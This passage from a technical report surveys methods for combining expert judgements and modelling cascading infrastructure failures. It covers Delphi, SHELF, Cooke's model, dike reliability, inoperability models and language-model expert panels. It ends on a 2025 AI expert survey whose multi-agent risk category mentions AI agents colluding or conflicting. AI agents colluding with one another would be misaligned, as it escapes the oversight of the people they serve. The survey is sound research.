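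The worst case was often perfect dependence, as expected when a rise in any input always pushes the result in the same direction. But Benoumechiara and colleagues also found cases where the worst pattern was less obvious. The 18 substations are a simple example, since the company with two generators is worst off when substations flood three at a time. An analyst who tested only independence and perfect dependence would get 27% as the highest probability of losing at least three substations, less than half the true maximum.

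The search covers only the types of copula that the analyst includes. A search limited to normal copulas with moderate correlations would miss the clustering of extreme floods that a Gumbel copula allows. The result can also be far too pessimistic, because the algorithm doesn't exclude physically impossible patterns. Experts can help even if they can't quantify the dependence. A hydrologist could explain that two rivers share the same storms, or that no known weather would flood exactly three of the 18 substations every time. In its planning, the company should therefore treat the 60% as a ceiling on the risk, not an estimate of it.

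## Combining the judgements of several experts

A cascade model needs one probability for each event, but experts rarely agree on one. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, give an example with synthetic figures modelled on a CReDo workshop. Ten experts estimate the probability that a pump at a pumping station fails during a flash flood. Eight answer between 33% and 49%, and the other two answer 9% and 11%. The average of all ten is 35%, but whether that is a good summary depends on why the two groups disagree.

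The main procedures differ in how they handle disagreement between experts. In the Delphi method, experts exchange written reasons without meeting. In the Sheffield framework, they discuss the question until they can agree on one distribution. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst weights each expert by their performance on test questions.

### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Wilson and colleagues describe a version for probability distributions.

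1. The organisers choose the experts, train them and send them all the same dossier of evidence.
2. Each expert fills in an online form alone. For a quantity such as the length of a power cut, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, three quantiles in between, and their reasons. A 5% quantile is a value that the expert thinks the true answer has only a 5% chance of falling below.
3. The organisers send everyone the whole group's answers and reasons, without names.
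4. The experts revise their answers or leave them alone. The exchange continues until nobody changes an answer or the group has completed a set number of rounds, usually two or three.
5. The analyst fits a distribution to each expert's final answers and averages the distributions, usually with equal weights.

Averaging experts' probability distributions can preserve disagreement that averaging their ranges would hide. If one engineer expects a power cut of 4 to 8 hours and another expects 20 to 30, averaging the limits gives a range of 12 to 19 hours, which neither believes. Averaging their distributions gives a distribution with two peaks, one near each engineer's estimate.

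Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a senior colleague, though they may still move towards the majority without good reason. A later section describes a study that used the method with 272 AI experts.

### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together with a facilitator.

1. The experts review the evidence, then privately write down their own quantiles or probabilities.
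2. The facilitator displays all the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences.
3. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion. The experts don't have to give up their own views.
4. The facilitator fits a curve and explains what it implies, for example a 10% chance that the power cut lasts more than 30 hours. The group adjusts the curve until it accepts these implications.

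The discussion can reveal links between sectors. However, Wilson and colleagues warn that a few vocal people can dominate, that experts may defer to rank, and that a workshop on several quantities typically takes days. CReDo's modified version produced one agreed figure for each item. In the pump example, someone who saw only such a figure would not know that two experts had earlier put the risk at about 10%.

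### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts instead of asking them to agree. The experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list on Cooke's website, includes 31 publications on natural hazards and 24 on civil aviation and structural reliability.

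For each seed question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The table shows two invented engineers who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% quantile | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% quantile | Calibration score |
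|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Engineer A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Engineer B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The analyst first measures how far the answers depart from the ideal:

T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

N is the number of questions, s_k is the share of true answers in interval k, and p_k is the ideal share. An empty interval adds nothing. For engineer A,

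T = 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 1.50

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Expert A scores 0.68. Expert B, whose 90% ranges missed four of the ten answers, has a T of 6.22 and scores 0.10.

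Calibration alone would reward an expert for giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is higher for narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers the true answer and every expert's quantiles, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's information is then

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the share of that range taken up by the expert's interval k. Suppose the range for a power cut is 0 to 100 hours once the analyst has included the rest of the panel. Engineer A's quantiles are 10, 30 and 70 hours, which gives 0.29. Engineer B's are 25, 30 and 40 hours, which gives 1.46. If these are also their averages over all the questions, the weights are

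weight = calibration × information

A: 0.68 × 0.29 = 0.20

B: 0.10 × 1.46 = 0.15

The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, so A has about a third more influence than B. But if two more answers had fallen outside B's ranges, one below and one above, B's calibration score would have been 0.0018 and A would have had about 75 times B's influence.

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains that the analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it. In the full version of the model, the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves only one or two experts. In the 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed, about three-quarters of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

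Ten seed questions, the median in Calleo's set of studies, may be too few for such drastic decisions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The formula also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If all ten concern damage from one storm that was far worse than anyone expected, each expert's answers will all be too low, and even a well-calibrated expert will look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. For three real studies with 18 to 21 seed questions each, Calleo estimates that the questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, although these estimates vary considerably with the assumptions.

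### Performance weights against equal weights

Equal weights avoid these problems, so performance weights are only worth using if they produce better estimates. The best-known evidence that they do is Cooke and Goossens's comparison of 45 studies, in which performance weights outperformed equal weights 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two weaknesses in this comparison. It scored the results by multiplying calibration by information, the same formula used to set the weights. It also scored them on the same seed questions used to set the weights, so it could not show whether good performance carries over to new questions.

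A common remedy is to leave out one seed question at a time, calculate the weights from the rest, and see how well the weighted panel predicts the missing answer. But this puts performance weights at a disadvantage. If the analyst leaves out a question that engineer B got badly wrong, B's calibration score rises from 0.10 to 0.27, which gives B more influence on the panel's answer to that question. Leaving out a question B answered well lowers the score to about 0.06.

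Wilson and colleagues used this test on the same 45 studies to compare their method, described below, with other methods. They estimated a 99.9% probability that their method predicts better on average than equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it predicts better on average than Cooke's model, even though the test puts Cooke's model at a disadvantage.

Calleo simulated panels of eight experts and tested them on new questions. When every expert kept some weight, the prediction errors were 13% to 19% smaller than with equal weights. Choosing the best-scoring cut-off, which left one or two experts with nearly all the weight, removed most or all of that advantage. Every panel included at least two poorly calibrated experts by design, so there were always weak experts to identify. Even so, the results suggest that analysts should use seed questions to reduce the influence of weak experts,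 not to select a single expert. Correcting the scores for related questions made them fairer to individual experts but did not improve the predictions.

### The dikes of the Dutch Rhine

In *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2022) applied Cooke's model to the failure of a whole system, to estimate the annual probability that at least one dike fails along the Dutch branches of the Rhine, excluding stretches affected by tides or lake levels. Engineers often suspect that the official assessment method overstates such probabilities. Applied to the whole country, it implies a dike breach every few years, which has not happened.

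Thirteen specialists from water authorities, research institutes, universities and consultancies took part, but one withdrew before the main questions. The ten seed questions included what the Rhine's highest flow would be in the coming December, and how many of 29 Japanese dikes had failed after water flowed over them during Typhoon Hagibis (the answer was ten). The table shows the scores of four of the remaining twelve experts.

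| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.374 |
| E | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.497 |
| L | 0.117 | 1.720 | 0.201 |
| N | 0.000001 | 2.030 | 0.000003 |

Expert N gave the narrowest ranges and received almost no weight. Experts D and E together held 58% of the total weight. The best-scoring cut-off would have left only Expert D, so the team kept all twelve experts.

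In the first approach, the experts estimated the peak flow at which at least one dike would fail, giving 1%, 5%, 25%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These define a curve that shows the probability of failure at each flow k. The team combined it with official statistics on how often such flows occur:

P(at least one dike fails in a year) = ∫ f(k) P(failure | k) dk

Most of the experts put the current dikes' annual probability of failure below 1 in 100. The paper's conclusion gives their estimates as 1 in 30 to 1 in 17,000, though its results section puts the lowest at 1 in 30,000. Combining the official model's figures for individual dike sections gives a probability between 1 in 15, if the sections fail independently, and 1 in 100, if they fail together. For dikes reinforced to the legal standard, the experts' typical estimate was 1 in 1,000, which is at the low end of the range the standards imply,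 1 in 215 to 1 in 1,000.

In the second approach, the experts judged how wrong the official models were about particular ways a dike can fail, such as piping, in which water seeps under the dike and carries away sand. They also estimated the range of water levels at which such failures happen. The team used these answers to adjust the official probabilities for 525 dike segments, then combined the segments. The results ranged from a 1 in 7,500 chance of failure per year to an implausible rate of more than one failure a year. For the same expert, the results of the two approaches could differ by a factor of 100.

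Rongen and colleagues trace the problem to wide ranges. Giving a dike a 5% chance of failing at a once-in-five-years flow adds 1 percentage point to its estimated annual probability of failure, while certain failure at a once-in-1,000-years flow adds only 0.1 points. Combining segments makes this worse, because if each of 525 segments independently has a 1% chance of failing at a given flow, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^525, or 99.5%. The experts received no feedback about these consequences and had not discussed the questions beforehand.

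The seed questions did not solve this problem. Experts D and E, the two best calibrated, gave such wide ranges that they put the probability of failure through piping at 10 to 100 times the official model's figure. There was also no clear relationship between an expert's calibration score and how consistent their answers were across the two approaches.

The direct estimates are more plausible, but they are not independent evidence against the official model. Before answering, the panel discussed the flow in the 1995 flood, about 12,000 cubic metres a second, and the flow that a recent river programme was designed for, about 16,000. Most estimates for the current dikes fell between these two flows. Some of the experts' agreement may therefore come from these shared reference points.

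### What cascades make harder

The dike experts had different specialities within one field, but a panel on cascades may have to cover power, water and telecoms. If the seed questions mix all three, a telecoms engineer who knows little about rivers could lose influence even on questions about telephone exchanges. Separate weights for each sector would avoid this, but would require thirty seed questions at ten per sector. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested subject-specific weights on panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights performed better when some were unreliable.

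Seed questions about joint failures are hard to find because their answers must come from records, which cascades lack. The dike study shows two ways round this. One question asked how likely the Meuse is to exceed 1,500 cubic metres a second within ten days of the Rhine exceeding 6,000 (the answer was 58%). It tests judgement about dependence using high flows, which are far more common than dike failures. The typhoon question used failures in another country. But if several questions are about failures in a single disaster, experts who are surprised by one answer are likely to be surprised by the others. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

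The experts may also share errors with one another. They may have taken the same courses, read the same incident reports and used the same software. If their errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8, and a hundred are worth just under 2. More engineers from the same company would add little, while one from another company or sector could add much more. A standard elicitation may even strengthen the correlation by giving everyone the same dossier. Wilson and colleagues cite studies that found strong correlations between experts' judgements, and note that Cooke's model assumes there are none.

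### Bayesian reconciliation

Wilson and colleagues developed a method that allows for this dependence. Their example of the ten experts shows how the method could help CReDo, which planned to use Delphi for large numbers of assets. The analyst treats the experts' answers as data and uses them to update the beliefs of a decision maker, such as the person responsible for the pumping station. After the last Delphi round, the analyst groups experts who gave similar written reasons. In the pump example, the eight higher estimates formed one group, averaging 41%, and the two lower ones formed another, averaging 10%.

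The model has two levels:

expert's probability ~ Beta(n_W p_g, n_W (1 − p_g))

group's probability ~ Beta(n_B p, n_B (1 − p))

Here p_g is the central probability for group g, and p is the overall probability the decision maker wants. The beta distribution describes how the experts scatter around their group's value and how the groups scatter around p. Larger values of n_W and n_B mean less scatter. Wilson and colleagues started both at about 10, then updated them using the data. At this starting value, experts in a group centred on 40% would typically be within about 15 percentage points of it.

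The reconciled probability was 30%, compared with 35% for the plain average. Eight experts with similar reasons provide less evidence than eight independent ones, so the two dissenters received more weight. Giving the groups equal weight would have produced 26%. The reconciled probability also depends on the decision maker's initial beliefs, especially when n_W and n_B are small.

For continuous quantities, a similar model combines the experts' quantiles. Wilson and colleagues applied it to a study of erosion in dams, grouping the eleven experts who had answered its eleven seed questions by type of job. The reconciled distributions were wider than most individual ones and predicted the true answers better than equal weights did. Wilson and colleagues did not group the experts in their test on the 45 studies, so that test gives little evidence on whether grouping helps.

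Grouping is a judgement, and it can't show which group is right. The two dissenters in the pump example might know about a flood wall that the others have forgotten, or might have assumed that a backup pump counts. In either case, clarifying the question and asking again would be better than settling on 30%.

### Panels of language models

Delphi studies are also slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the experts with language models. Each panel has five personas, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst, created by giving one model five different descriptions of its role. Another model mediates, summarising the answers for the next round. A three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months. A two-round panel using GPT-5.1 repeated one published study of ten quantities in eleven minutes, for about $11.

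Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are sets of hacking and security tasks for AI agents. The panel saw most agents' success rates and predicted the one left out. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation was negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels depended heavily on that information.

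These results are good, but the questions were fairly easy because the panel could compare each missing agent with similar ones. The results also came from a single round, so they don't show that the Delphi exchange improves accuracy. The models' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then ran two-round panels on questions that human experts had answered in three studies. In one study, two human panels had estimated how much a language model would help someone develop malware. Their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points. But in a study of ransomware, the median estimate of how many attackers had access to the most capable model was 30 from the human experts, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. For sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models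 gave about half the human estimate. These comparisons don't show which estimates were right, and none tested joint failures.

Five personas on one model should not count as five experts. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before the mediator's summary and 0.5 points after it. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by an average of 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 points after it. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model instead of another persona, and could treat each model as one group in Wilson and colleagues' method.

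Even different models can share a mistake. One question in the ransomware study concerned the average ransom among victims who pay, which the briefing put at $550,000. The briefing also stated that 30% of victims pay, and four of the five personas on each model wrongly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus persona read the question correctly but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the mediator reported that the others' estimates were much lower. Clearer wording fixed the misreading on both models. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces. They recommend judging an estimate's uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than by the final spread.

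## Calculating a cascade and its uncertainty

Once a panel has estimated each system's losses and the strength of each link, the analyst uses those figures to estimate the total damage. Multiplication is enough for a single chain of events. But power and telecoms can form a loop, in which a loss of power disables telecoms and the loss of telecoms then causes further power loss. The inoperability input–output model calculates the level of losses at which such a loop settles.

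### The inoperability model

The model adapts Leontief's input–output analysis, a method from economics that traces how a change in one industry affects the others. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems*, give the basic equation as

q = Aq + c

- q lists each system's inoperability, the share of its planned output that it fails to deliver. It runs from 0 (normal service) to 1 (no service).
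- c lists the share that each system loses directly, for example because a storm has damaged its own equipment.
- A is a table of the links. Its entry a_ij is the share of output that system i loses when system j stops completely.

Suppose a storm directly removes 30% of a region's power and does no direct damage to telecoms. Experts judge that a complete telecoms failure would cost the power system 20% of its output, and that a complete power failure would cost telecoms 60%. Then

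power loss = 0.3 + 0.2 × telecoms loss

telecoms loss = 0.6 × power loss

Substituting the second line into the first gives a power loss of 0.3 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), or 34%, and a telecoms loss of 20%. Following the damage round the loop gives the same result. The 30% loss of power causes an 18% loss of telecoms, which reduces power by another 3.6 percentage points, which reduces telecoms by another 2.2 points, and so on. The additions shrink quickly because each trip round the loop adds only 12% as much loss as the one before. If the experts had put telecoms' dependence on power at 0.9 instead of 0.6, power would lose 37% and telecoms 33%.

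For any number of systems, the solution is q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where A is the table of links between systems and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying A by itself gives the effects of two-step routes between systems, and the formula adds up the effects of routes of every length.

Experts need to give only one number for each link. These numbers are proportions of lost output, so they can be meaningfully multiplied, unlike scores from 1 to 5. But as with the pumping station's power cuts, the model counts some damage twice if the analyst enters the total power loss of 34% as the direct loss. It then calculates a power loss of 39%.

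The equation also doesn't cap losses at 100%. In an example from Clavijo Mesa and colleagues, two systems have links of 0.6 and 0.3, and a direct loss of 80% in one leads to total losses of 98% in that system and 59% in the other. With a direct loss of 90%, the first system's total loss would be 110%.

### Adding time and severity

A dynamic version of the model follows the losses from one time step to the next:

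q(t + 1) = q(t) − Kq(t) + KAq(t) + Kc(t)

K contains a recovery rate, k, for each system. At each step, a system's loss moves a fraction k of the way from its current level towards the level that its own damage and its suppliers' condition would produce. For a system that takes 14 days to restore, Clavijo Mesa and colleagues calculate a k of 0.33 per day.

Suppose power and telecoms both recover at that rate once the storm has passed. After one day, the power loss has fallen from 34% to 24%, but the telecoms loss is still 20% because it came entirely from the power system. The power loss drops below 5% on the seventh day. It would have done so on the fifth if power did not depend on telecoms.

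The recovery rates can come from experts' estimates of restoration times or from past disasters. *The Interdependence and Recovery of Critical Infrastructure Networks Following Major Disruptions*, a thesis on New Zealand's networks, fits statistical models to recovery curves from natural disasters around the world. But the same rate, k, also controls how quickly a system loses service when its suppliers fail. A telephone exchange that fails after 8 hours on batteries and then takes two weeks to repair would need one value of k for the failure and another for the recovery.

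Both versions assume that losing half the power does half the damage of losing all of it. Backup supplies make this unlikely, since a waterworks may keep running through small power losses but stop when the loss is large. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues therefore let each coefficient change with the severity of the supplier's loss. They tested this on a power network of 57 nodes and a water network of 85. Neither represents a real city, and the water network's layout comes from an electrical test system. They simulated 1,000 random disruptions in each network and recorded the effect on the other. The coefficient for water's dependence on power was 0.37 for power losses between 30% and 50%, and 0.93 for losses above 70%. The table shows the resulting water loss before any recovery.

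| Power loss | Water loss with a fixed coefficient of 0.93 | Water loss with a coefficient that varies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 19% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% |

The 19% is doubtful because the 0.37 is already an average water loss for power losses of 30% to 50%, yet the calculation multiplies it by the power loss. Without that multiplication, the water loss would be 37%. That figure is too high, because the averaging counts every result at the top of its range, so a water loss anywhere between 20% and 60% counts as 60%. In a smaller example from the same paper, this choice gives a coefficient of 0.65, while using the middle of each range would give about 0.45. The reason for letting the coefficient vary is still sound, but it is unclear how much this improves on a fixed coefficient, because the multiplication lowers the estimate and the averaging raises it.

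Clavijo Mesa and colleagues used simulation partly to rely less on experts, who have difficulty judging indirect effects. An analyst without a detailed network model could adapt the idea by asking experts how much water service would be lost if the power system lost 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its output. This takes four times as many questions, so it suits the few links that matter most. In the simulation, the failure of one water treatment plant could stop the whole water network, which a sector-level question would not reveal. With a backup generator at that plant, an 80% power loss would initially reduce the water supply by 45% instead of 75%.

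### Cascades close to the threshold

The loop between power and telecoms adds little damage because it returns only 12% of the loss each time. Loops that return nearly all of it are much harder to estimate. A branching model is the simplest way to see this. It starts with one failure and assumes that each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

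1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

An error of 0.05 in R has little effect when R is 0.5, since the total stays between 1.8 and 2.2. When R is 0.9, the same error means the total could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Some cascades still die out by chance, but others continue until nothing is left to fail.

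Experts would probably estimate R indirectly. They might say that each site supplies six others and that each of those has a 15% chance of failing if that site fails, which makes R 0.9 and the expected total 10 failures. If the true chance is 16%, the expected total is 25. If it is 17%, R is 1.02 and the formula no longer applies. No panel can reliably tell 15% from 17% for an event its members have rarely seen.

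Disagreement between experts has a similar effect. If one expert puts R at 0.8 and another at 0.95, the average is 0.875, which gives a total of 8. But the two experts' own totals are 5 and 20, which average 12.5. Near the threshold, the analyst should therefore calculate each expert's total separately before combining them. Averaging R over conditions that change with time also gives too low a total. A grid with an R of 0.85 for half the year and 0.95 for the other half has an average R of 0.9, which gives a total of 10, but its average cascade contains about 13 failures.

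An average of 10 is also a poor guide to the size of a typical cascade. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. With R at 0.9, 41% of cascades end with the first failure. About one in 60 reaches 100 failures or more, and these account for roughly a third of the average. A company could record dozens of small cascades without seeing a large one.

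Real networks differ from the branching model. They have a limited number of sites, and two failures may hit the same one, so the formula overstates large cascades in small networks. R can also rise during a cascade, as the remaining power lines take on more load, or fall as operators intervene.

The inoperability model has the same threshold. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues use fixed coefficients of 0.93 for water's dependence on power and 0.99 for power's dependence on water. A loss of power therefore causes a water loss that feeds back to power at 92% of the original size, and repeating this loop multiplies the direct loss by 12.6. For a 50% direct loss of power, the full equation would give a total loss of 630%, which is impossible. The water losses in the earlier table stay below 100% only because they stop at the first step, from power to water. In the dynamic model, Clavijo Mesa and colleagues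 found that such strong links prolong the recovery, because neither system can recover far without the other.

### Electricity and transport in New Zealand

Simulation can also test and revise the links that experts describe. In *Quantifying system-level dependencies between connected electricity and transport infrastructure networks*, Zorn, Pant and colleagues (2021) started with experts' judgements of how New Zealand's airports, ferries, railways and petrol distribution depend on electricity. They compared these judgements with a simulation of the national networks and updated them using the results.

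The simulation was useful mainly because it covered a far wider range of possible relationships than an expert's single curve. Suppose an expert says that losing 20% of the electricity supply would close 10% of airport capacity. That may be a fair average, but the outcome depends on which substations fail. One set could close the country's busiest airport, while another of the same size could leave every airport open. Zorn and colleagues ran many disruptions and combined the results with the experts' judgements into a new set of curves.

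The simulation also identified the substations that matter most to transport. In cities, many of these are close to the transport assets. For petrol, the team traced the routes from bulk storage terminals to filling stations and found that some roads are more important than their traffic counts suggest. An electricity expert might have overlooked those roads, and a transport planner ranking roads by traffic would have put them too low. The new curves still depend on how well the simulation represents the real networks, and agreement between the curves and the experts would not prove either right.

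*Evaluating the Magnitude and Spatial Extent of Disruptions* (2020) measures how disruption varies from place to place when a local failure spreads across national networks and affects people far away. The inoperability model can't show which towns lose service, because it gives one figure for each sector.

The balance between direct and indirect damage affects whether companies should strengthen assets or add backups, a question raised in *Interdependent Infrastructure Projects*, a workshop presentation (Zorn, 2021). It reports that direct damage accounts for only 53% of disruptions to users. In a branching model, direct failures make up a share 1 − R of the total, so 53% would correspond to an R of 0.47, well below the threshold. The comparison is loose because the 53% is a share of user disruptions, while the model counts failed assets.

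The balance can be different for another hazard. Deep South Challenge's *Infrastruture disruption from coastal flooding Project Summary* (2024) finds that direct disruption dominates nationally for the first 20 cm of sea-level rise. It advises infrastructure owners to focus for now on their own exposed assets, not on backups such as spare power supplies for every asset. Experts who estimate how much cascades add to the damage therefore need to specify the hazard.

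### Which uncertainties researchers examine

Reilly and colleagues sort the sources of uncertainty in the calculations above into two groups. System uncertainty concerns the infrastructure and the people who run and use it. Modelling uncertainty arises when an analyst reduces that system to equations. The table gives the main kinds in each group, with what Reilly and colleagues found in published studies.

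| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Treatment in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | How much power reaches a pumping station | The most common kind, but no study considered whether the connecting cable itself might fail |
| Spatial | Whether a storm that blocks a road also brings down the power line beside it | Some simulations explore it |
| Temporal | When a mobile mast's generator runs out of fuel | Many studies include time, but fewer include uncertainty about it |
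| Operational | Which line the power company repairs first | Very little on how such decisions affect other systems |
| Informational | Whether the water company knows when its power will return | Most studies of decisions assume that everyone has complete information |
| Model inputs | Whether a coefficient is 0.6 or 0.9 | The most common modelling uncertainty, but few studies examine it |
| Model form | Whether losses grow in proportion or suddenly past a threshold | No study addresses it directly |
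| Missing factors | A squirrel that chews through a power line | Studies largely avoid it |

Reilly and colleagues found little work on three other kinds of system uncertainty: how changes in regulation affect linked systems, how the public reacts to a disruption, and uncertainty in the digital links between systems. There may be exceptions, because they selected influential studies rather than attempting a comprehensive review, and their paper dates from 2021.

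Several utilities told a member of the team that after a power cut they often don't know when the systems they rely on will return, so they can't plan repairs in a sensible order. A model that assumes every company has perfect information will therefore tend to underestimate recovery time, even if the experts estimated each repair time correctly.

In another example from Reilly and colleagues, a water system needs large amounts of natural gas to run key pumps, but only during a power cut. A panel that described a normal day would rate the system's dependence on gas as zero.

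Reilly and colleagues suggest studying the form of the model through model intercomparison, a practice from climate research. Several teams answer the same question with inputs that are as similar as possible, so the remaining differences in their answers come mainly from how they built their models. The teams then discuss these differences and design further tests. Researchers could start with Shelby County, Tennessee, since many groups have already modelled its networks.

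### Calculating with ranges

Analysts usually handle uncertain inputs with simulation, sensitivity analysis or bounds. The storm example can illustrate all three. Suppose the experts give a range for each input instead of a single figure. The last column shows how far the telecoms loss moves from its best estimate of 20% when one input varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Telecoms loss |
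|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss of power | 30% | 20% to 40% | 14% to 27% |
| Power's dependence on telecoms | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 19% to 24% |
| Telecoms' dependence on power | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 10% to 33% |

In a simulation, a computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the losses, and repeats this thousands of times. If all values in each range are equally likely and the draws are independent, 90% of the calculated telecoms losses fall between about 10% and 38%. Reilly and colleagues cite work by Barker and Haimes that puts probability distributions from experts into the inoperability model.

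Drawing the inputs independently may make the result look more certain than it is, because an expert who overrates one link may overrate the others too. If all three inputs are high or low together, 90% of the results fall between 7% and 51%. Treating linked floods as independent causes the same problem, but here the errors in the estimates may be linked.

Sensitivity analysis identifies which input most affects the result. The table does this by changing one input at a time. Telecoms' dependence on power has the largest effect, so the analyst should spend any remaining time with the experts on that link. The same approach works for larger models. *A Proposal for Infrastructure Adaptation and Cascading Failures for Black Swans* (Hoff, 2023) simulated failures spreading from power to water in a synthetic version of Phoenix and compared several thresholds for when power lines fail, including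 115%, 135% and 245%.

Changing one input at a time misses how inputs reinforce one another. Adding the three separate increases to the best estimate would give a telecoms loss of 43%, but setting all three inputs to their highest values gives 56%. The ranking also depends on the ranges the experts gave. If they were overconfident about power's dependence on telecoms and gave too narrow a range, that link would look less important than it is.

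Interval bounds use only the ends of the ranges. Telecoms loses 6% with every input at its lowest value and 56% with every input at its highest. This method needs no assumptions about which values are likely or whether the inputs move together, so it suits experts who will give only a range. But the bounds do not show how likely a 50% loss is. They can also become useless near the threshold. If experts put R between 0.8 and 1.05, the expected total runs from five failures to the whole network.

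None of these calculations can correct an error in the model itself. Suppose the experts overlooked that the storm would also directly remove 10% of telecoms. Adding this to the original figures raises the telecoms loss from 20% to 32%, almost as much as raising the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.9. If telecoms instead had enough backup power to cope with any power loss below 35%, power would lose only its original 30%, telecoms would lose nothing, and the loop would never start. A telecoms loss of zero is outside even the widest bounds of 6% to 56%. An analyst should therefore calculate the bounds separately for each form of the model that the experts consider plausible.

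## What AI experts say about risks from interacting agents

The infrastructure panels described so far estimated specific quantities, such as the length of a power cut or the river flow at which a dike fails. In 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts a much broader question, about how much harm interacting AI agents will cause within five years. They asked the same question about 23 other risks and published the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research group MIT FutureTech led the study with the University of Queensland.

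The study's category of "multi-agent risks" covers harm from the agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and harm from how a system of agents is structured. The second kind includes cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses, and a lack of shared information and trust. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in this category.

Saeri and colleagues point out that earlier surveys mostly asked about AI as a whole. In one forecasting tournament, for example, participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. That estimate does not separate out the risk they attributed to interacting agents.

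### Who took part

The team invited 826 people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and from other experts' nominations. Of these, 163 completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. All participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the participants, 102 worked at universities and nine worked at companies developing the most advanced AI.

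These rules did not require experience with multi-agent systems, or with power, water or telecoms. Participants chose their own areas of expertise and rated severity only in those areas.

The study ran Delphi rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, they saw comments, at least some of which came with an AI-generated summary. The survey automatically filled in each person's earlier answers. This saved time, but a person could have left a rating unchanged either because they still agreed with it or because they were rushing.

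### How the panel measured harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows the three most relevant to cascades.

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Brief local power cut | Under $10,000 |
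| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | City-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power, or a nationwide internet blackout | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Several countries without power | More than $100 billion |

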